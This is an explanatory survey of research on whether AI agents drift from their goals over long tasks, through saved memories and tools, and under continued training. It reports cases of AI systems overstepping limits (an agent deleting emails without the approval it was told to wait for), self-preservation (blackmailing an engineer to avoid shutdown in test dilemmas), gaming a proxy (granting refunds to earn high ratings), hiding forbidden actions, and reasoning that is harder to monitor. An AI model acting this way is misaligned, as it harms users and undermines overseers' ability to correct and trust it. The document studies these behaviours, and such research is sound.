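AI systems go through an estimated 25 to 120 training cycles in one human generation. If people lift the penalties and stop favouring aligned systems, and alignment carries a 5 per cent disadvantage per cycle, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value after 50 cycles. The decline is slower if people still favour aligned systems when restoring systems after failures. In simulations of that case, systems still chose the aligned action at least 87 per cent of the time on average during the first human generation, although selection was slowly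 moving that share towards a long-run level of between 20 and 48 per cent.

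## Have AI systems drifted between human checks?

Models of competing AI lineages can show which behaviour would spread under assumed conditions, but experiments are needed to find out whether real AI systems drift from their instructions when nobody corrects them. Researchers have looked for such drift within a single long task, in the notes and tools an agent keeps for later, and in the network when training continues without close human review.

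A change in behaviour doesn't prove that an agent has acquired a new aim. The agent may have forgotten an instruction, copied a pattern from earlier in its work, or made a mistake. If it forgot an instruction, it should follow it again once someone repeats it, whereas an agent with a new aim should keep pursuing that aim, including in ways it hasn't used before.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an AI agent that seemed to forget an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. The same procedure had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction to wait while condensing the mail to fit its working memory. It began deleting emails, and she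 had to run to her computer to stop it. When Yue asked whether it remembered being told to wait, it said that it did and that it had broken the rule. Its answer is weak evidence that it still had the instruction when it deleted the emails, because her question had just reminded it.

The same article reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of test runs. This figure treats an agent that oversteps in its first minute the same as one that oversteps after a day of good behaviour, so it doesn't measure drift.

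### Goals that training left open

Earlier experiments studied goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers moved it, agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

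In the same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it despite the penalties.

As with the agent in the maze where every door was red, training did not determine which goal these agents learned. Their goals did not change during use, so more frequent checks would only have exposed the problem sooner.

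Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found a similar ambiguity in language models. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec, a statement of how a model should behave. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which Model Spec the documents discussed. The alignment training examples were evidently compatible with more than one set of values. The method also made models misbehave much less when acting as agents.

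### Drift within one long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift during use by putting language models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. They gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, representing three months, the agent received new prices and could buy or sell stocks. Some stocks suited low emissions and the others suited high profits, so the agent had to choose between the two.

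News articles and emails then pressed the agent towards the other goal. An email might argue that pension funds needed better returns, for example, but no message told the agent to change its goal. The researchers compared each agent with the same model working without pressure:

drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share with pressure

An agent that invested 80 per cent of its budget in the right stocks without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure scored 0.2. Negative scores counted as zero. The researchers ran each comparison 20 times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

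When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 steps. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its only one, and that it should ignore the other, almost eliminated the drift. So some of the original drift may have been a reasonable reading of unclear instructions. A fund manager who keeps getting complaints about pollution might conclude that the owners care about it.

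In a harder version, agents had to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards cutting emissions, and recognise when to switch. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they tended to keep pursuing profit after it ended. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested its budget wrongly in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of its old stocks. Some of those runs had a temporary phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of investing wrongly in each run would still complete 240 runs without doing so about 9 per cent of the time.

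This failure to switch could mean that a temporary goal had become a permanent one, as money can for someone who first wanted it to buy something else. Arike and colleagues tested simpler explanations. When they replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, the agents drifted much less in nearly all cases, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with meaningless strings. The more of these strings an agent had in its record, the worse it did afterwards.

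Since no agent had a reason to value meaningless strings, this result suggests agents tend to continue whatever pattern they find in their own record. But most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant. At the end, the researchers also asked the agents which goal they were following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong one, while GPT-4o mini usually named the wrong goal or a mixture of the two goals. So GPT-4o mini's description of its goal changed along with its purchases, but it could have inferred that description from the same record.

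In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They gave the models clear instructions and ran each test ten times. Apart from minor fluctuations, every newer model scored zero for drift throughout the 30 steps under pressure. Only GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, drifted.

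The newer models did worse when they inherited another model's mistakes. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps, then handed its fund and record to another model for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason in writing before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

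When the inherited record included a temporary goal lasting 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most of the other models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks. This looks more like imitation or incomplete correction than a new aim. The wording of the instructions was part of the problem for GPT-5 mini. In the test without a temporary goal, it recovered fully only when told explicitly that the whole budget included stocks it already held. Adding that sentence made little difference to most other models.

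Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency room. They told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while the agents came under pressure from deaths in the queue and messages from administrators to treat the sickest first. Most newer models followed the instruction, and most went back to following it after taking over from GPT-4o mini. In this test, "drift" meant moving towards what most people would consider better behaviour, so a low score is evidence of obedience rather than good values.

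Nobody corrected the agents during these runs, so the experiments don't show how much it would help to give feedback more often. The weaker models drifted more after longer temporary phases, so an earlier check would probably have found less to correct. *No algorithm can certify AI agents keep their goals, SUSTech paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a theoretical model that places checks every 13 steps for an agent that gets 95 per cent of its steps right. If errors are independent, such an agent has a 51 per cent chance of completing 13 steps without an error. But the takeover experiments suggest that errors aren't independent, since a record full of bad decisions makes another bad decision more likely.

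The runs were also short by current standards. Arike and colleagues note that AI agents can solve engineering problems that take an expert an hour, and may write millions of tokens doing so. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked for 88 hours. Zero drift over 30 steps of a simple trading game is weak evidence that agents won't drift during much longer tasks.

### Memories and home-made tools

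A fresh session gives less protection if the agent has saved notes, because what it learned in one session can influence the next. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that improve themselves by keeping memories, writing tools, reorganising their work or continuing to train. They call it "misevolution" when such improvement has unintended and harmful results.

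A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and saved the strategies it learned to a memory. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests without the memory and 54.4 per cent with it. Its success rate at producing harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 40 sets of memories for agents working in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each set recorded past actions and how people had rated them. None of the seven models tested gave an unsafe answer without the memories, but leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers in more than 60 per cent of cases when they had them. In the medical example, the agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply, because past patients had liked being reassured.

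Agents can also change how they organise their work. An automatic search started with a program that asked Qwen2.5-72B for an answer, and looked for a better arrangement for coding tasks. The best one it found generated three answers and tended to choose the most detailed, which for a harmful request could also be the most dangerous. The model's parameters did not change in any of these experiments.

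Shao and colleagues tried to repair each system by adding a short instruction. They told agents with memories to treat those memories as references rather than rules, and told the program that chose among answers to pay attention to safety.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
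| Organisation of the work | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory of past ratings | Unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

A single sentence was partly successful, which suggests that the agents had not acquired a settled new aim. The coding agent's behaviour may reflect habit, since its memory was full of examples of getting code to work. Some of the fall in refusals could also come from reading a lot of extra text, whatever its content. Giving the agent the same amount of unrelated text would help separate the two explanations.

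The behaviour of agents that remembered past ratings is closer to evolutionary drift, because they pursued high ratings, a proxy that had previously accompanied good service. Shao and colleagues followed one customer service agent for 100 rounds, testing it on ten questions after every ten rounds. It behaved well until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

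This agent received plenty of feedback, and the feedback caused the problem. More frequent ratings would probably have taught it the same mistake sooner. An overseer who read only the ratings would have seen an improvement, but one who checked the refunds could have found the mistake at round 60 and deleted the memory.

Memories can also carry attitudes. Hall and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, quote a note in which Gemini 3 Pro warned its future self about systems that enforce rules arbitrarily and advised it to "remember the feeling of having no voice". The note still ended with an instruction to carry out the task as given. Hall and Nguyen discuss this as "preference drift", but language models are trained on many complaints about bad jobs, and the model may be imitating them. To show a lasting change, researchers would have to find that such notes change how the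 model behaves in later sessions.

The evidence on tools mostly concerns mistakes. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task for which they might write a tool, then a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time. In about half of these failures the tool was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records without removing ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient.

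Agents were even worse at judging tools from the internet. When researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, the best of six models rejected only 7.3 per cent of the copies. When told to assess safety first, that model rejected 69 per cent. This was not drift, because the agents had never been good at the task, but a bad tool can affect everything an agent later does with it.

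### Training without close review

When training continues, the network itself changes, so starting a new session won't restore the old behaviour. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns from trying to solve them. All the models, which had 7 or 14 billion parameters, became less safe on standard tests of how they respond to harmful requests. In a longer analysis, they trained two of the models for 200 steps and tested them every ten. Safety declined gradually rather than collapsing suddenly, as it did in the customer service agent.

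An agent that learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures changed in a similar way. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided fraudulent websites.

Shao and colleagues describe this as forgetting, which fits the evidence better than the idea that the models acquired a new aim. The models mostly did harm when someone asked for it or set a trap for them. They had trained for success at their tasks, so nothing maintained their earlier caution. The inherited goals in Ackley and Littman's simulation decayed in much the same way when good instincts protected the agents from the consequences.

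Correcting the damage afterwards was difficult. A round of safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its starting level. The researchers did not test whether mixing safety examples into every stage would have worked better, so we don't know how much correcting more often would help.

Further training doesn't always make behaviour worse. In its experiments with documents about aligned and misaligned AI, OpenAI went on to train a model about the size of its o4-mini on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. Scores on all but one of the conversation tests improved during this stage, even though it included no safety training. The exception was a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced.

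The two results are hard to compare. OpenAI's tests covered deception, harmful advice and compliance with its rules for model behaviour, while most of Shao and colleagues' tests measured responses to harmful requests. A model could become both more honest and more willing to help with something dangerous. OpenAI also chose the problems for its model, whereas the models in the other experiments generated much of their own training.

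More systems may soon learn after release. According to Hall and Nguyen, Adaption Labs raised $50 million in February 2026 to build models that learn continuously without retraining. A developer could test such a model before release, but the results would gradually go out of date as the model learned.

### Do trained values carry over?

Millidge argues that good values probably carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied how far such values carry over, using fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had behaved badly. In one, an AI system learned that it was about to be shut down and could blackmail an engineer to prevent this.

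They concluded that the main cause was a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations with a user, but in the test the model acted by itself, using tools. The bad behaviour had not developed during a long period of use. The researchers tried several ways of closing the gap in Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it then blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

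| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them and explaining why | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of good behaviour had little effect unless they also contained good reasons. The set that worked best for its size showed a user facing the dilemma and the model only giving advice, although this looked much less like the test. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this revision, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

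Training on close imitations of the test could also hide a problem without solving it, because it improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This supports Yudkowsky's warning that training on staged dangers may teach habits that apply only in similar situations. The advice training results suggest that other methods can teach something broader.

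Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI found no such benefit in agent tasks. Its documents described AI systems choosing a good action over a bad one, while Anthropic's gave a fuller account of Claude's character and reasons. Anthropic's later training, unlike OpenAI's, also targeted harmful behaviour. We can't tell which of these differences mattered.

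Even the successful training may not have given the model values that apply everywhere. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the fictional dilemma had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. They also didn't test a model through the long series of discoveries that worries Byrnes.

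Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how neural networks work inside, has shifted towards research that can help with safety soon. The team wants to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will shape the alignment of future models. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber attacks at real people and systems, and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. These incidents are serious whether or not the systems' aims had changed. To find out why they happened, the team examines the network's internal activity as well as the model's written output.

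That kind of examination is becoming more important because written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If checks catch less, people will have to check more often to keep the gap in the oversight model the same size.
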